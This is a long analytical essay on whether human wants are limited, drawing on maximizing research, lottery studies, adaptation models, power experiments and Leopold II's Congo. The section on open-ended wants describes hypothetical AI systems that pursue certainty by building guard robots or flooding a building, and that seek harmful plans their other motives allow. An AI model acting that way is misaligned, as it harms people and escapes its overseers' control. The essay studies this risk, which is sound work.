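Cheek and Schwartz propose that maximizing combines a goal, choosing the best, with a strategy, comparing many alternatives. Later findings support this distinction. Cheek and Ward (2019), in *When Choice Is A Double-Edged Sword*, found that people who sought the best had more positive experiences of choice, while people who compared many alternatives had more negative ones. *Maximization strategies in relationship and career enhances life satisfaction through meaning making* cites a meta-analysis with a similar pattern for well-being. The evidence no longer comes only from questionnaires, since *Maximizers Abandon More Before Decisions, Regret More After Decisions, and Re-Maximize More* (2025) used shopping records from Taobao, China's largest online marketplace,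 to measure how people searched.

None of this shows that maximizers want anything extreme. A student who wants the best available job is choosing among ordinary jobs and may not want unlimited pay. To find out how much people want, researchers have to ask them about amounts.

### Ideal amounts of good things

In *How much is enough in a perfect world?*, Hornsey, Bain and colleagues (2018) asked people to choose their ideal levels of several good things. The first study had 2,392 participants in nine countries and regions, and the second had 5,650 in 27. Average ideals mostly fell between 70 and 80 on scales from 0 to 100 for health, freedom, happiness, pleasure and self-esteem. In the first study, more than a third of people chose the maximum for health, but fewer than a tenth chose it for happiness.

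Participants could also write in any ideal IQ or lifespan. In the first study, the average ideal IQ was about 123, and only 0.3 percent of people asked for more than 228, which the researchers took as the highest score ever recorded. The median ideal lifespan was 90 years with normal aging and 120 years with a pill that gave eternal youth. With the pill, 29.3 percent wanted to live forever. Whether people want an extreme amount therefore seems to depend heavily on what they are offered.

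How much people want also depends on culture. Hornsey and colleagues expected more moderate ideals in places shaped by traditions such as Buddhism, Confucianism and Hinduism, which treat good and bad experiences as connected. People in those places chose lower ideal levels for themselves, and the median lifespan they chose, if they could stay young forever, was 100 years, compared with 150 elsewhere. If culture explains the difference, people learn at least part of their moderation and could perhaps unlearn it.

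Answers like these are hard to take literally. A happiness score of 100 meant never being sad, even when a friend died, so someone who declined it wasn't simply refusing more of a good thing. The IQ question came with a diagram that labeled 130 as above average and 160 as exceptionally gifted, which may have drawn people toward familiar numbers. Lifespan answers may also change as people age. A woman who asks for 120 years might, at 119 and still young, want one more, and if she felt the same way every year, she could live forever without ever having wanted to.

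### Ten million dollars or a hundred billion

Money is a better test in one respect, because it has many uses and people can spend it on others. Bain and Bongiorno (2022), in *Evidence from 33 countries challenges the assumption of unlimited wants*, asked 7,860 people how much money they would want in their "absolutely ideal life". Participants chose among imaginary lotteries with prizes that rose tenfold at each step from $10,000 to $100 billion, enough at the time to make the winner the richest person in the world. *How much money do people want to achieve their ideal life?* (Bain, 2022) explains that participants were told every lottery offered the same chance of winning. They did not have to accept worse odds, work long hours or commit a crime to get a larger prize.

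In 86 percent of the countries, most people chose $10 million or less. Most Americans, however, wanted at least 95 million euros, according to CORDIS's *So you want to be very rich?*. The share who chose the top prize ranged from 8 to 39 percent across countries.

These people tended to be younger, to live in cities and to value power, success and independence. They were more common in countries that accept inequality and emphasize the group, although the University of Exeter's *Who wants to be a billionaire?* notes that China had few of them despite fitting that description. They were also more likely than others to say they would use the money to help people, but when they ranked their values, they gave helping others no more importance than anyone else did.

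The size of this minority depends on how the question is asked. In *Do people believe that you can have too much money?* (Haesevoets, Dierckx and Van Hiel, 2022), 327 Belgians chose repeatedly between two lottery wins of up to 10 billion euros. About a third belonged to a group that generally preferred the larger sum across the whole range, and this group was somewhat less generous when dividing points with another person. When British participants instead rated amounts one at a time, no group's expected satisfaction kept rising with the amount. Many people apparently expect £10 million and £100 billion to make them equally happy, but some of them would still take the £100 billion if offered both side by side.

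People may also have trouble imagining such sums. At $1 million a day, spending $100 billion would take about 274 years.

Evidence about ordinary goods avoids this problem. In *Are people's economic wants insatiable?*, Bain and Bongiorno (2024) reanalyzed surveys of 11,865 Americans from 1975 to 1991 and found that about a third reported no unfulfilled economic wants. The surveys used a list of ten goods, including a vacation home and a second car. A person who had everything on the list could still have wanted something that wasn't on it, such as a yacht, and aspirations may rise after people get what they wanted.

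### When "good enough" still goes too far

Even a goal that a modest amount would satisfy can lead to extreme behavior. Suppose a robot's only goal is to have a full cauldron, and it scores 1 if the cauldron is full and 0 if it isn't, so extra water earns nothing. Pouring in four buckets has a 99.9 percent chance of success. Building a hundred more robots to guard and refill the cauldron raises the chance to 99.99 percent, so a robot that maximizes its expected score will build them. It can always find another precaution, since it can never be completely certain of success.

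This robot maximizes a probability, so it isn't a satisficer in Simon's sense. A robot that accepted any plan with at least a 99.9 percent chance of success wouldn't need the guards, but a plan that included them would still pass. So would flooding the building, since that also fills the cauldron. The robot's choice then depends on the order in which it considers the plans. If some part of its planning favors, say, plans that take the fewest words to describe, it may consider the flood first. The robot might also hand the job to another machine that maximizes, if that seemed good enough.

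People seldom behave like the robot that wants certainty, and this seems to be mainly because they want other things too. Leaving home early might give a traveler a 99 percent chance of catching a flight, and sleeping at the airport might raise that to 99.9 percent. If missing the flight would cost $500, the extra safety is worth $4.50, and hardly anyone would give up a night in bed for that. When failure would be terrible, as in aircraft design, people do pay a lot for small gains in reliability.

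This restraint weakens as precautions become less of a burden to the person who takes them. A dictator could make sure of catching a flight by grounding every plane in the country until he arrived, and other people would suffer the delays.

A false bomb threat would also delay the plane. It meets the standard of getting the traveler on board, and it takes less effort than a night at the airport. Most travelers never think of it, which fits Pope's view that people compare a short list of ordinary plans. Those who do think of it nearly always reject it because it fails other standards, unrelated to catching planes. Unlike the wish for a night in bed, those standards don't depend on how much the plan inconveniences the traveler.

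People with obsessive-compulsive disorder behave more like the robot. They may go back to a locked door thirty times, though each check barely raises the chance that it is locked. About 2 percent of people have the disorder at some point in their lives. Many of them know the checking is excessive and wish they could stop, so it seems to come more from a fault in the feeling that a task is finished than from an unusually strong desire for safety.

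### One open-ended want

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI with a complicated mixture of preferences will probably have at least one that is open-ended, meaning that no amount can satisfy it, and that one such preference is enough to make the whole mixture open-ended.

Arithmetic supports the first step. If each preference independently has a 1 percent chance of being open-ended, a mind with 100 preferences has a 63 percent chance of containing at least one open-ended preference, and a mind with 500 has a 99 percent chance. Real preferences aren't independent, but a large mixture of them could easily contain an open-ended one.

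For the second step, imagine a man with unlimited wealth who can satisfy all his wants for $10 million, except that he mildly enjoys owning paintings and would always enjoy one more. He spends the first $10 million on a house, his family and travel. He spends the rest on paintings, however weak his preference for them, because he has no other use for the money.

In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, Carlsmith accepts that optimizing the world very hard for even slightly wrong long-term goals would probably leave it worthless to humans. But other motives can outweigh an open-ended preference, and he mainly emphasizes motives that reject particular actions, whatever those actions would achieve. The collector may want every painting and still refuse to steal one. His refusal doesn't weaken when he has enough of something, so it can restrain him however rich he becomes. We can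 therefore infer from his open-ended preference how he would use spare money, but not what he would do to get more.

In every country, most people turned down the top prize, the $100 billion lottery. Human beings have complicated mixtures of preferences, so if Yudkowsky and Soares's argument applies to them, nearly everyone should have chosen that prize. It cost nothing extra, and a winner could have given away any money left over. Charity evaluators estimate that the best programs save a life for roughly $5,000. At that price, $100 billion would save 20 million people, and it would save 2 million even at ten times the price. Most people care at least a little about strangers' lives, and it is hard to name a number of rescues after which another child's death would stop mattering.

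The survey can't distinguish between three possible explanations for their answers. Their concern for strangers may have a limit. Or perhaps they thought that nobody should have so much money, or feared what it would do to them, and those motives outweighed an open-ended one, as Carlsmith's reply allows. Or they could have pictured a pleasant life for themselves and never thought about giving the money away. The last explanation is the least reassuring, because a few minutes' reflection might change their answers.

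It is also a poor test of how firmly people hold to their prohibitions, because it removed any need to break one. The absolutists in Ginges and Atran's studies are more informative. Offers of money made them angrier instead of persuading them, so at least some human motives do not yield when more money is offered.

But a prohibition covers only certain actions. Carlsmith acknowledges the concern that an AI with long-term goals would look for a harmful plan that its other motives happened to allow. People do this too. Someone who would never rob a neighbor may spend years looking for a legal way to pay no tax.

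## Does adaptation limit human wants or renew them?

Most people in Bain and Bongiorno's lottery survey thought $10 million or less would give them an ideal life, but few of them had probably ever had that much money, and having it might change how much they wanted. In bodily satiation, people stop pursuing a thing because the want fades as the body gets what it needs, as when a meal ends hunger. Hedonic adaptation may instead lead people to pursue more, because their standards rise to match what they have. A raise that delights someone in January may seem ordinary by December.

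### Hunger and the set point

Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, give a mathematical account of satiation. The body keeps quantities such as temperature, water and blood sugar near ideal levels, called set points. In the model, an animal's drive D is its distance from those set points:

D(H) = (Σ |hᵢ* − hᵢ|ⁿ)^(1/m),

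where hᵢ is the current level of one quantity, hᵢ* is its set point, and *n* and *m* control how steeply the drive grows. If an outcome changes the body's state by K, its reward is the reduction in drive:

r = D(H) − D(H + K).

Suppose an animal is 4 units short of water and needs nothing else. If *n* is 4 and *m* is 2, its drive is the square of the shortfall, or 16.

| Unit of water | Drive before | Drive after | Reward |
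|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 16 | 9 | 7 |
| 2nd | 9 | 4 | 5 |
| 3rd | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| 4th | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 5th | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| 6th | 1 | 4 | −3 |

The fifth unit takes the animal past its set point, which is punishing, so the animal does best to stop at four. A single drink of eight units would be worth nothing, because it would leave the animal as far above the set point as it started below it.

Keramati and Gutkin prove that if an animal prefers earlier rewards to later ones, the behavior that earns the most reward also keeps its body closest to the set points. A perfect maximizer of this kind of reward would therefore go to the set point and stay there. Maximizing leads to extremes only when the thing maximized keeps growing. The animal couldn't gain by making itself thirsty for the pleasure of drinking. Losing a unit of water would lower its reward by 1, and if it values a reward one step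 later at 90 percent of an immediate one, drinking the unit back would add only 0.9.

In the model, one need also lowers the value of satisfying another. If the same animal is 4 units short of food as well, its first unit of water is worth about 4.3 instead of 7. This resembles a mild form of Kruglanski's motivational imbalance, in which a strong need suppresses the others.

But satiation doesn't always stop an animal at the right amount. An animal must judge from taste and smell what food will do for its body, so saccharin can attract it without supplying any energy. Keramati and Gutkin represent very tasty food by adding a constant bonus to the reward. With a bonus of 2, the fifth unit in the table would be worth 1 and the sixth −1, so the animal would take one unit too many and then stop. The bonus moves the stopping point but doesn't remove it, which fits Hall's experiment, where people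 overate but did not eat without limit.

The body can also adjust to a drug. In one experiment, animals received ethanol every day after a warning signal. Their temperature fell at first, but the fall gradually disappeared over eight days because they learned to warm themselves in advance. When the signal came without ethanol, their temperature rose above normal. If a drinker's body similarly learns to counteract the pleasant effects of alcohol, the drinker will need more alcohol to feel the same.

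### A standard that moves

The body has no set point for money. In the model, money gains value because it leads to things like food and warmth, so a person with only bodily needs would stop wanting it after securing those things for life. Hedonic adaptation is one explanation of why people keep wanting money.

A simple version makes satisfaction *s* the difference between what a person has, *y*, and the standard they judge it by, *z*:

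sₜ = yₜ − zₜ.

The standard then moves toward what the person has:

zₜ₊₁ = zₜ + a(yₜ − zₜ),

where *a* is the speed of adaptation, between 0 and 1. This is the same kind of update as in reward learning, where a fully expected reward produces no error.

Suppose a man is used to earning $50,000 a year and gets a raise to $60,000. Each year, his standard (the income he is used to) moves halfway toward his new income (*a* = 0.5).

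| Year | Satisfaction if he stays at $60,000 | Income that would keep his satisfaction at 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | $60,000 |
| 2 | 5 | $65,000 |
| 3 | 2.5 | $70,000 |
| 5 | 0.6 | $80,000 |
| 10 | 0.02 | $105,000 |
| 20 | 0.00 | $155,000 |

To keep feeling as he did after the first raise, he needs another $5,000 every year for as long as he lives.

In *Evolutionary Efficiency and Happiness* (2007), the economists Luis Rayo and Gary Becker think natural selection would favor a standard that moves. They treat happiness as a measuring instrument that helps people choose between actions. A brain can produce only a limited range of happiness and can't detect very small differences within that range.

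A hypothetical forager's happiness runs from 0 to 1, and she can't notice differences smaller than 0.05. If her scale stretched evenly from no fruit to 1,000 pieces, she couldn't tell a tree with 20 pieces from one with 60. A scale from 0 to 100 would let her tell them apart. But in a rich season, when every tree had more than 100 pieces, all of them would make her equally happy and she would have no reason to look for the best. Her scale works best if it shifts with the season, as a pupil widens in the dark.

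In the basic model, the ideal scale sets happiness at its maximum when the harvest reaches the standard and at its minimum when it doesn't, so an enormous harvest feels no better than one that just reaches the standard. The best standard is an accurate forecast of what the forager can achieve. If good and bad fortune tend to persist, that forecast may be her last harvest. Her chance of being happy is then the same in every period, however much she has gathered before.

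Rayo and Becker point out that a person who understood their own adaptation might gain by harvesting less today, since that could lower tomorrow's standard. But they also cite research in which people underestimated how much they would adapt. The model explains why a moving standard would have helped hunter-gatherers, but it does not show how closely real people's standards follow their fortunes.

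### How far do people adapt?

The most famous evidence comes from a 1978 study by the psychologist Philip Brickman and two colleagues. They compared 22 lottery winners with 22 people who had not won and 29 people paralyzed in accidents. On a scale from 0 to 5, the winners rated their present happiness at 4.00 on average, the comparison group at 3.82 and the accident victims at 2.96. The winners took less pleasure than the comparison group in ordinary things such as eating breakfast or talking with a friend.

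The study can't show that people adapt to almost anything, though later writers often cited it as proof. The accident victims were almost a point less happy than the comparison group. The groups were also so small that, if scores typically varied by about a point, the winners could really have been 0.8 points happier than the comparison group. The researchers also did not measure anyone's happiness before the win or the accident.

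Replication Index (2026) objects that adaptation theory also fails to explain lasting happiness, such as that of couples who stay happy together for 50 years. *Social comparison and segregation reveal well-being traps* cites evidence that marriage and unemployment can permanently change people's well-being, and that people adapt at different speeds. Adaptation is evidently common but often incomplete.

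Lotteries provide better evidence when researchers compare players who won different amounts, because chance decides who gets the larger prize. Erik Lindqvist, Robert Östling and David Cesarini did this in 2020 with Swedish players who had won 5 to 22 years earlier. Larger prizes raised life satisfaction, and the effect showed no sign of fading. The effects on happiness and mental health were smaller, and the title of Stockholm University's *A large lottery win makes us more content with life* adds "but not necessarily happier". The related paper *Association Between Lottery Prize Size and Self-reported Health Habits* reports that each $100,000 raised satisfaction with personal finances by 0.067 standard deviations. People may therefore get used to wealth in their daily moods but still judge, correctly, that their lives have improved.

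Surveys show a similarly weak but lasting connection between income and happiness. In 2010 Daniel Kahneman and Angus Deaton reported that Americans' daily happiness stopped rising at an income of about $75,000. Matthew Killingsworth later used smartphones to ask 33,391 employed adults at random moments how they felt, and found no such plateau. Killingsworth, Kahneman and Mellers (2023) reanalyzed the smartphone data in *Income and emotional well-being* and concluded that happiness keeps rising with income for most people and levels off above $100,000 only among the least happy 15 to 20 percent. Arslan (2024) reanalyzed the same data in *The miseries that remain may yet be alleviated* and found little evidence even for that plateau.

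But the rise is small. Median happiness was about 5 points higher on a 100-point scale at $250,000 a year than at $15,000. Happiness rose with the logarithm of income, so each doubling of income went with roughly the same gain. If this pattern continued, median happiness would be another 5 points higher at about $4.2 million a year, and 5 points higher again at about $69 million.

According to Knowledge at Wharton's *Can Money Buy Happiness for Millionaires*, Killingsworth found that wealthy groups rated their satisfaction with their lives close to 6 on a 7-point scale, compared with just above 4 for people with low incomes. These surveys compare different people at one time, so they can't show that the money caused the difference. They do suggest that having more money is associated with a better life at every level of wealth, whereas drinking stops being pleasant once thirst ends.

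### When does the pursuit end?

The reassuring interpretation is that adaptation makes extremes less worthwhile. Someone who sacrifices friends and health for a fortune will find that much of the pleasure fades, while the pain of the losses may not. Anyone who notices this has a reason to spread their effort over several parts of life. The alarming interpretation is that no achievement satisfies people for long, so they keep returning to the same pursuit. Even if they only want a little more each time, they can end up going as far as their means allow.

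Whether adaptation limits wants or renews them depends partly on how fast standards rise. In *The Role of Income Aspirations in Individual Happiness*, Stutzer (2003) analyzed interviews in which more than 4,000 Swiss residents said what household income they would consider "sufficient". People with 10 percent more income named a figure 4.2 percent higher on average. Among people with the same income, those with higher aspirations were less satisfied with their lives. The gap between income and aspirations predicted satisfaction so well that also knowing the level of income barely improved the prediction.

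Suppose a woman earns 5,000 francs a month and thinks 6,000 would be enough. If her aspirations follow Stutzer's average, she will want about 6,480 when she reaches 6,000, and about 6,690 when she reaches 6,480. Each increase is smaller than the last, and she will be content at about 6,850. But if her aspirations rose by the same percentage as her income, she would always want a fifth more than she had. After ten raises of a fifth each, she would be earning about 31,000 francs and aiming for 37,000. Adaptation leads to endless striving only if aspirations keep up with gains, and in Stutzer's data they lagged well behind.

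This is encouraging, but "sufficient" is a low standard. The average household in the study already earned more than it called sufficient, and many of these people would presumably have welcomed more. Some of the correlation may also arise because people with expensive tastes work harder to earn more. Stutzer also found that aspirations rise faster after people become richer than they fall after people become poorer. People who are used to wealth may therefore fight hard to keep it, even if it no longer gives them much pleasure.

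### Why wants for rank are different

A meal satisfies hunger regardless of what other people eat, but a person's rank depends on what other people have. Suppose two neighbors with houses of 100 square meters each want a house 10% larger than the other's. The first extends to 110, the second to 121 and the first to 133. After twenty extensions the larger house covers about 673 square meters, though neither neighbor wanted more than a small lead. If they had wanted only to match each other, they would have stayed at 100. Families competing over their children's education face the same problem.

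Natural selection probably acted less strongly to limit the desire for rank than the desire for food. Beyond a certain point, extra food brings discomfort and few additional offspring, but a higher rank could still bring better mates and more allies at a rival's expense.

Rayo and Becker show that people might compare themselves with others even if rank brought no such advantage. In a year when everyone gathers a lot of fruit, the weather probably deserves the credit, so a forager learns more about her own choices by comparing her harvest with her neighbors'. In one version of their model, her standard is

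last year's harvest + the change in her neighbors' average harvest.

If she goes from 50 to 55 while her neighbors go from 60 to 70, her standard is 60 and she is disappointed despite her gain. If nothing changes the next year, her standard falls to 55 and the disappointment ends. So people can get used to a lower rank as well as a higher one, which would reduce some of the competition.

Stutzer found signs of such comparisons. Among people with the same personal income, aspirations were 1.9 percent higher where the community's average income was 10 percent higher. Higher living costs could explain part of this, but the effect was nearly twice as large among people who had contact with their neighbors. In *Income and Well-Being*, Yu and Chen (2016) studied 30,144 people in 162 Chinese counties and concluded that both absolute and relative income reduce negative emotions, but only relative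 income improves positive ones. If so, making everyone richer would reduce negative emotions without improving positive ones.

Wanting high rank does not always lead to extremes, because people can partly choose whom they compare themselves with. The best player in a small chess club may be content with that position, and people who rank low at work may rank high in a choir. But a player who wins every game at the club may start to care about the national championship. People can also rise by pushing others down. For example, one of the two neighbors could stop building and persuade the town to forbid the other's next extension.

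## What do people do with sudden wealth or great power?

Most people have limited money and influence, so their moderation may show only that they can't afford anything extreme or wouldn't get away with it. People who suddenly become rich, or who rule with almost nobody able to stop them, are a better test of what human values lead people to do when these limits weaken.

### Life after a lottery win

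Lotteries distribute money by chance, so researchers can compare winners of large prizes with similar people who won little or nothing. Imbens, Rubin and Sacerdote (2001), in *Estimating the Effect of Unearned Income on Labor Earnings, Savings, and Consumption*, surveyed people who had played the Massachusetts lottery in the mid-1980s. The major prizes averaged about $1.1 million, paid over 20 years. For every extra dollar of prize money per year, winners earned about 11 cents less from work. They had saved about 16 percent of the prize money they had received by the time of the survey.

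The 43 biggest winners received an average of $160,000 a year, in 1986 dollars. About ten years after winning, their cars were worth $29,600 and their homes $218,100 on average, compared with $16,700 and $174,900 for people who had won only small prizes. The share of big winners with earnings from work fell from 70 percent the year before they won to 33 percent six years after. Age explains part of the fall, since two-fifths were over 55 when they won. Only 42 percent of the winners contacted returned the survey, and those who had squandered their winnings might have been especially unlikely to reply.

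Official records avoid that problem. *The Effect of Wealth on Individual and Household Labor Supply* (Cesarini, Lindqvist and colleagues, 2017) followed about 200,000 Swedish lottery players. A prize of 1 million kronor, about $140,000, reduced a winner's annual earnings by about 11,000 kronor, or 5.5 percent of the average, for more than ten years. Earnings fell mostly because winners worked fewer hours. Winners were no more likely than other players to change employers or occupations.

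American lottery winners seem to cut back on work more than Swedish winners. *How Americans Respond to Idiosyncratic and Exogenous Changes in Household Wealth* (Golosov, Graber and colleagues, 2023) used the tax records of 90,731 winners of at least $30,000. Each extra $100 of wealth reduced a household's annual earnings by about $2.30, roughly twice the Swedish figure. For every dollar of the prize that households used in a given year, they earned 50 cents less, paid 10 cents less in tax and spent 60 cents more. They saved most of the prize for later years. Golosov and colleagues argue that earlier American studies underestimated these effects because they understated the fall in earnings and overstated the gain in wealth.

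Chan, Bales and colleagues (2026) reviewed the research in *Work, Wellbeing, and Choice* and concluded that the vast majority of lottery winners keep working, even after large wins. The Massachusetts results suggest that winners of the very largest prizes are less likely to do so. Either way, winners treat money as one good among several, since someone who wanted as much money as possible would have no reason to give up wages for free time.

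Winners don't seem to use their money to gain power either. *Pocketbook Politics* (Brännlund, Cesarini and colleagues, 2024) found that winners of large prizes in Sweden were no more likely to vote or run for office. An extra $100,000 lowered the chance of becoming a candidate by 0.06 percentage points from a base of about 2 percent, which is too small a change to distinguish from zero. A survey of 3,362 players found no evidence that prizes had changed their moral values, although winners of large prizes were more opposed to taxes on wealth, property and inheritance.

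Crime shows a similar pattern. In *Does Wealth Inhibit Criminal Behavior?*, Cesarini, Isen and colleagues (2025) estimated that a $100,000 prize raised a Swedish lottery player's chance of a criminal conviction within seven years by 0.19 percentage points, from an average of 3.77 percent. The true effect could plausibly range from a fall of 0.11 points to a rise of about 0.5. Wealth evidently doesn't turn many people into criminals, but it could slightly increase the conviction rate.

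People who run into financial trouble after a windfall were often under extreme financial stress before it, according to the Roosevelt Institute's *Understanding the Effects of Windfalls* (2023), though news reports often describe winners who ruin themselves.

These studies are good evidence about private spending but much weaker evidence about how people use power. A lottery winner still has to obey the law, and even $10 million gives a person little control over anyone else.

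### Does power change people or reveal them?

In 2003 the psychologist Dacher Keltner and two colleagues proposed that power loosens people's inhibitions. They argued that powerful people have more rewards within reach and less reason to fear punishment, so they pursue what they want more freely. People with little power pay more attention to threats and act more cautiously.

A rival view is that power mainly reveals aims people already had. *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone* (Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues, 2015) cites two studies that fit this view. In one, power made people more self-interested if morality was not important to how they saw themselves. In the other, it had this effect on people who tended to treat relationships as exchanges.

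The two views overlap, since a person who loses inhibitions will act more on existing aims. But if power only reveals aims, an honest person should stay honest after gaining it, whereas if power also makes other people's losses matter less to that person, their earlier honesty may do little to keep them honest.

Sabey, Shanklin and colleagues (2025), in *The Approach-Inhibition Theory of Power*, combined results from 813 samples with 269,534 participants and found good support for Keltner's theory. Power seemed to influence behavior mostly through emotion. The lead author, Tyler Sabey, also thinks that power magnifies tendencies people already have. In the W. P. Carey School of Business' *Why power makes people bolder* (2026), he compares power to caffeine and notes that powerful people are more likely both to help others and to act aggressively.

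### Leaders who set their own pay

In their first experiment, Bendahan and colleagues randomly chose 162 students at a Swiss business school to be leaders and put each in charge of one or three followers. The leaders decided how much real money they and their followers received. By default, a leader with one follower received 220 points and the follower received 190. The leader could give up 10 points to give the follower 20 more, or take an extra 50 points and leave the follower with 60 fewer. Some leaders had a fourth option, which gave them an extra 150 points and left their followers with 180 fewer. The table shows how likely leaders were to choose a selfish option, as estimated by the researchers' statistical model.

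| Followers | Three options | Four options |
|---|---|---|
| One | 39% | 59% |
| Three | 61% | 78% |

Before the second experiment, the researchers asked participants what a responsible leader should do. About 81 percent chose the default, 16 percent the generous option and 3 percent the selfish one. The researchers told everyone these results. The 168 leaders then made 15 decisions each. Some leaders, chosen at random, each gained two more followers after the fifth decision and a more selfish option after the tenth.

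Most leaders had said beforehand that a responsible leader would not choose the selfish option. Of the leaders who said this, 47 percent of those with little power never chose it in the last ten rounds, compared with 19 percent of those who gained power. Leaders who scored higher on a test of honesty behaved better at first, but honesty did not reduce the effect of gaining power. This counts against the view that power only reveals people's existing aims. Gaining power had a stronger effect on people with high testosterone, but it also made people with low testosterone more selfish. Mead et al. (2018) suspected that power corrupts some people by increasing their sense of entitlement.

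The experiments don't prove that power changed anyone's values. In the second experiment, the selfish option took 60 points from a single follower but only 20 from each of three. A leader who disliked hurting any one person badly could therefore choose it more often with three followers without caring any less about others. The fourth option also offered three times as much extra money, so some leaders may have been willing to act selfishly for that sum but not for the smaller one. Whatever the reason, people who had endorsed a norm often broke it once they could gain more by doing so.

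### Findings that failed to replicate

Many studies of power try to make participants feel powerful, for example by asking them to write about a time when they controlled someone else, rather than giving them actual power. In two of the three preregistered studies in *Does the Sense of Power Influence Reputational Concern?*, standard methods of this kind had no significant effect on how powerful people felt. *Effects of Participant Displeasure on the Social-Psychological Study of Power* (2019) found that recalling power did not improve people's mood as expected. *Social and Personal Power* reports null effects on the tendency to pursue rewards and attributes them to a change in the instructions.

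Lammers, Dubois and colleagues offer a partial defense in *Ease of Retrieval Moderates the Effects of Power*. In four experiments, the effects of recalling power shrank or reversed when people found it hard to think of an example. That could explain some of the failures, but it also means the exercise can have opposite effects on different people.

Some famous claims about power have weaker support. Psychologists once reported that standing in an expansive posture raised testosterone and made people take more risks. According to SPSP, a professional society for social psychologists, a 2015 replication by Eva Ranehill and colleagues found that such poses made people feel more powerful but did not change their hormones or willingness to take risks. In 2012 Paul Piff and colleagues reported that drivers of expensive cars were more likely to cut off other drivers and pedestrians, but Minah Jung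 and colleagues repeated the observations in a 2023 paper and did not find this pattern. The Stanford Prison Experiment of 1971, in which students playing guards mistreated students playing prisoners, is also poor evidence. The researcher Thibault Le Texier found in its archives that the organizers had coached the guards.

These failures are a reason to trust Sabey's review less, because combining hundreds of studies doesn't remove a bias that many of them share. They matter less for Bendahan's experiments, in which leaders controlled real payments averaging about $59 in the second study.

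### Leopold II in Belgium and the Congo

Leopold II became king of the Belgians in 1865. Under Belgium's constitution, his official acts needed a minister's signature, and parliament controlled taxes and spending. For decades he wanted a stronger army and an end to the system that let richer families pay someone to serve in their sons' place. Parliament did not agree until 1909, and he signed the law three days before he died.

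Leopold also wanted a colony, although most Belgian politicians did not, so he acquired one for himself. From 1885 to 1908 he was the absolute ruler of the Congo Free State, where no parliament could refuse him. He never visited it. His government claimed all the land it considered vacant, and when world demand for rubber soared in the 1890s, its agents forced villagers to collect rubber from wild vines. Soldiers took women hostage until the men delivered enough, and they burned villages and killed people who resisted. Officers often demanded a severed hand for each bullet as proof that a soldier hadn't wasted it.

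Nobody counted the dead, and estimates of the population loss from killing, hunger, disease and a fall in births range from about 1 million to 10 million or more. The journalist E. D. Morel and the British consul Roger Casement publicized the abuses, and Belgium took over the colony in 1908.

The political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita uses Leopold to show how much institutions matter, because Leopold governed both Belgium and the Congo in the same years. In Belgium he needed the cooperation of politicians who answered to voters, while in the Congo he needed only officials and soldiers, whom he could pay from the profits.

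Another difference was that Leopold, who shared the racism of many Europeans of his time, probably cared less about Africans than about Belgians. Private companies used similar methods to collect rubber in the neighboring French Congo, although France had an elected parliament. The voters who could restrain a government lived in Europe, far from the people who suffered.

Leopold's aims were fairly ordinary. He wanted money, prestige and grand buildings in Belgium, not a perfect society like the one the Khmer Rouge tried to build. The harm came from what he ignored. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example, a system that optimizes only for revenue and engagement cuts the community's well-being to zero, even though its objective doesn't penalize well-being. Leopold similarly sacrificed Congolese lives for rubber because he gave those lives little weight and nobody with power over him represented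 the Congolese people's interests.

### How often do autocrats commit mass killing?

One king's case can't show how common such atrocities are, and the rate depends heavily on which cases a study includes. The political scientist Barbara Harff (2003) studied 126 civil wars and regime collapses that began between 1955 and 1997. Genocide or political mass murder began during 35 of them, or 28 percent. But these countries were already in crisis, when mass killing is most likely.

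Barbara Geddes, Joseph Wright and Erica Frantz counted 280 autocratic regimes that existed at some time between 1946 and 2010. If a different one of these regimes was responsible for each of the 35 genocides and political mass murders in Harff's data, that gives a rough rate of one in eight autocracies. The true share could be lower, because some regimes were responsible for more than one case and some perpetrators weren't autocracies. It could also be higher, because Harff's data cover fewer years.

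The Early Warning Project, which the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum helps run, uses a lower threshold of 1,000 civilians killed within a year because they belonged to a particular group. By this definition, a new mass killing begins in slightly more than 1 percent of countries in an average year. The risk accumulates over a long period of rule. A regime with a constant risk of 1 percent a year would have a 14 percent chance of at least one mass killing in 15 years.

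Most autocratic regimes, then, do not commit mass murder. This supports the claim that most people with power seek nothing extreme only if "extreme" means mass murder. Many rulers who kill relatively few people still jail their critics, steal fortunes or build personality cults. Saparmurat Niyazov, who ruled Turkmenistan until 2006, renamed January after himself and April after his mother, and put up a golden statue of himself that rotated to face the sun.

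Even rulers who give up power willingly may have done great harm. King Jigme Singye Wangchuck of Bhutan moved his country toward democracy and abdicated at 51, though many of his subjects wanted him to keep ruling. But in the early 1990s his government had driven out roughly 100,000 Nepali-speaking people, about a sixth of the population.

### Four explanations for restraint

Moderate values are only one possible reason a powerful person does nothing extreme. If they are the reason, the person should stay restrained even when nobody is watching and nothing stands in the way. Lottery winners pass a mild version of this test, since few spend everything on a single pleasure. The Swiss leaders were anonymous and faced no punishment, and about a fifth of those who gained power still kept to the norm they had endorsed. The rest broke it at least once, and just over half of all those who gained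 power broke it in at least half of the last ten rounds.

Outside constraints explain Leopold's behavior in Belgium better than his values do, and they probably explain much of the moderation of elected leaders too. A 2005 study by the economists Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken found that leaders' deaths in office from natural causes or accidents changed economic growth in autocracies but had little effect in democracies. This suggests that a leader's personal qualities matter most where few institutions limit the leader. If so, the good behavior of a president or prime minister is weak evidence about what that person would do without courts and elections.

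Some rulers are restrained only by a lack of means. A medieval king might have wanted to control every household in his kingdom, but he had no way to watch them all. Leopold relied on steamboats and modern rifles to control an enormous territory, and on a new market for rubber tires to make it profitable. If most rulers are limited by their means, we should expect them to act more extremely as technology improves, even if their values stay the same.

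*Fear of losing power* can restrain a ruler when no law does. Every autocrat depends on soldiers and officials who might join a coup, and a ruler may leave a popular religion alone to avoid a revolt. But fear also drives rulers to kill. Harff's cases began during civil wars and regime collapses, when governments had most reason to worry about their survival, and Stalin's purges killed many people he saw as possible rivals. Making rulers more secure would remove both a reason for restraint and a reason for violence, so its overall effect is hard to predict.

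The evidence from both lotteries and the Congo is consistent with people having fairly moderate private wants but often weak concern for strangers. A lottery winner who wants a better house and more free time can get both without hurting anyone, while an unconstrained ruler whose wants are not much stranger can satisfy them at other people's expense. On this interpretation, moderate wants keep people's own lives from becoming extreme but do much less to keep them from harming others.

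### Who gets power?

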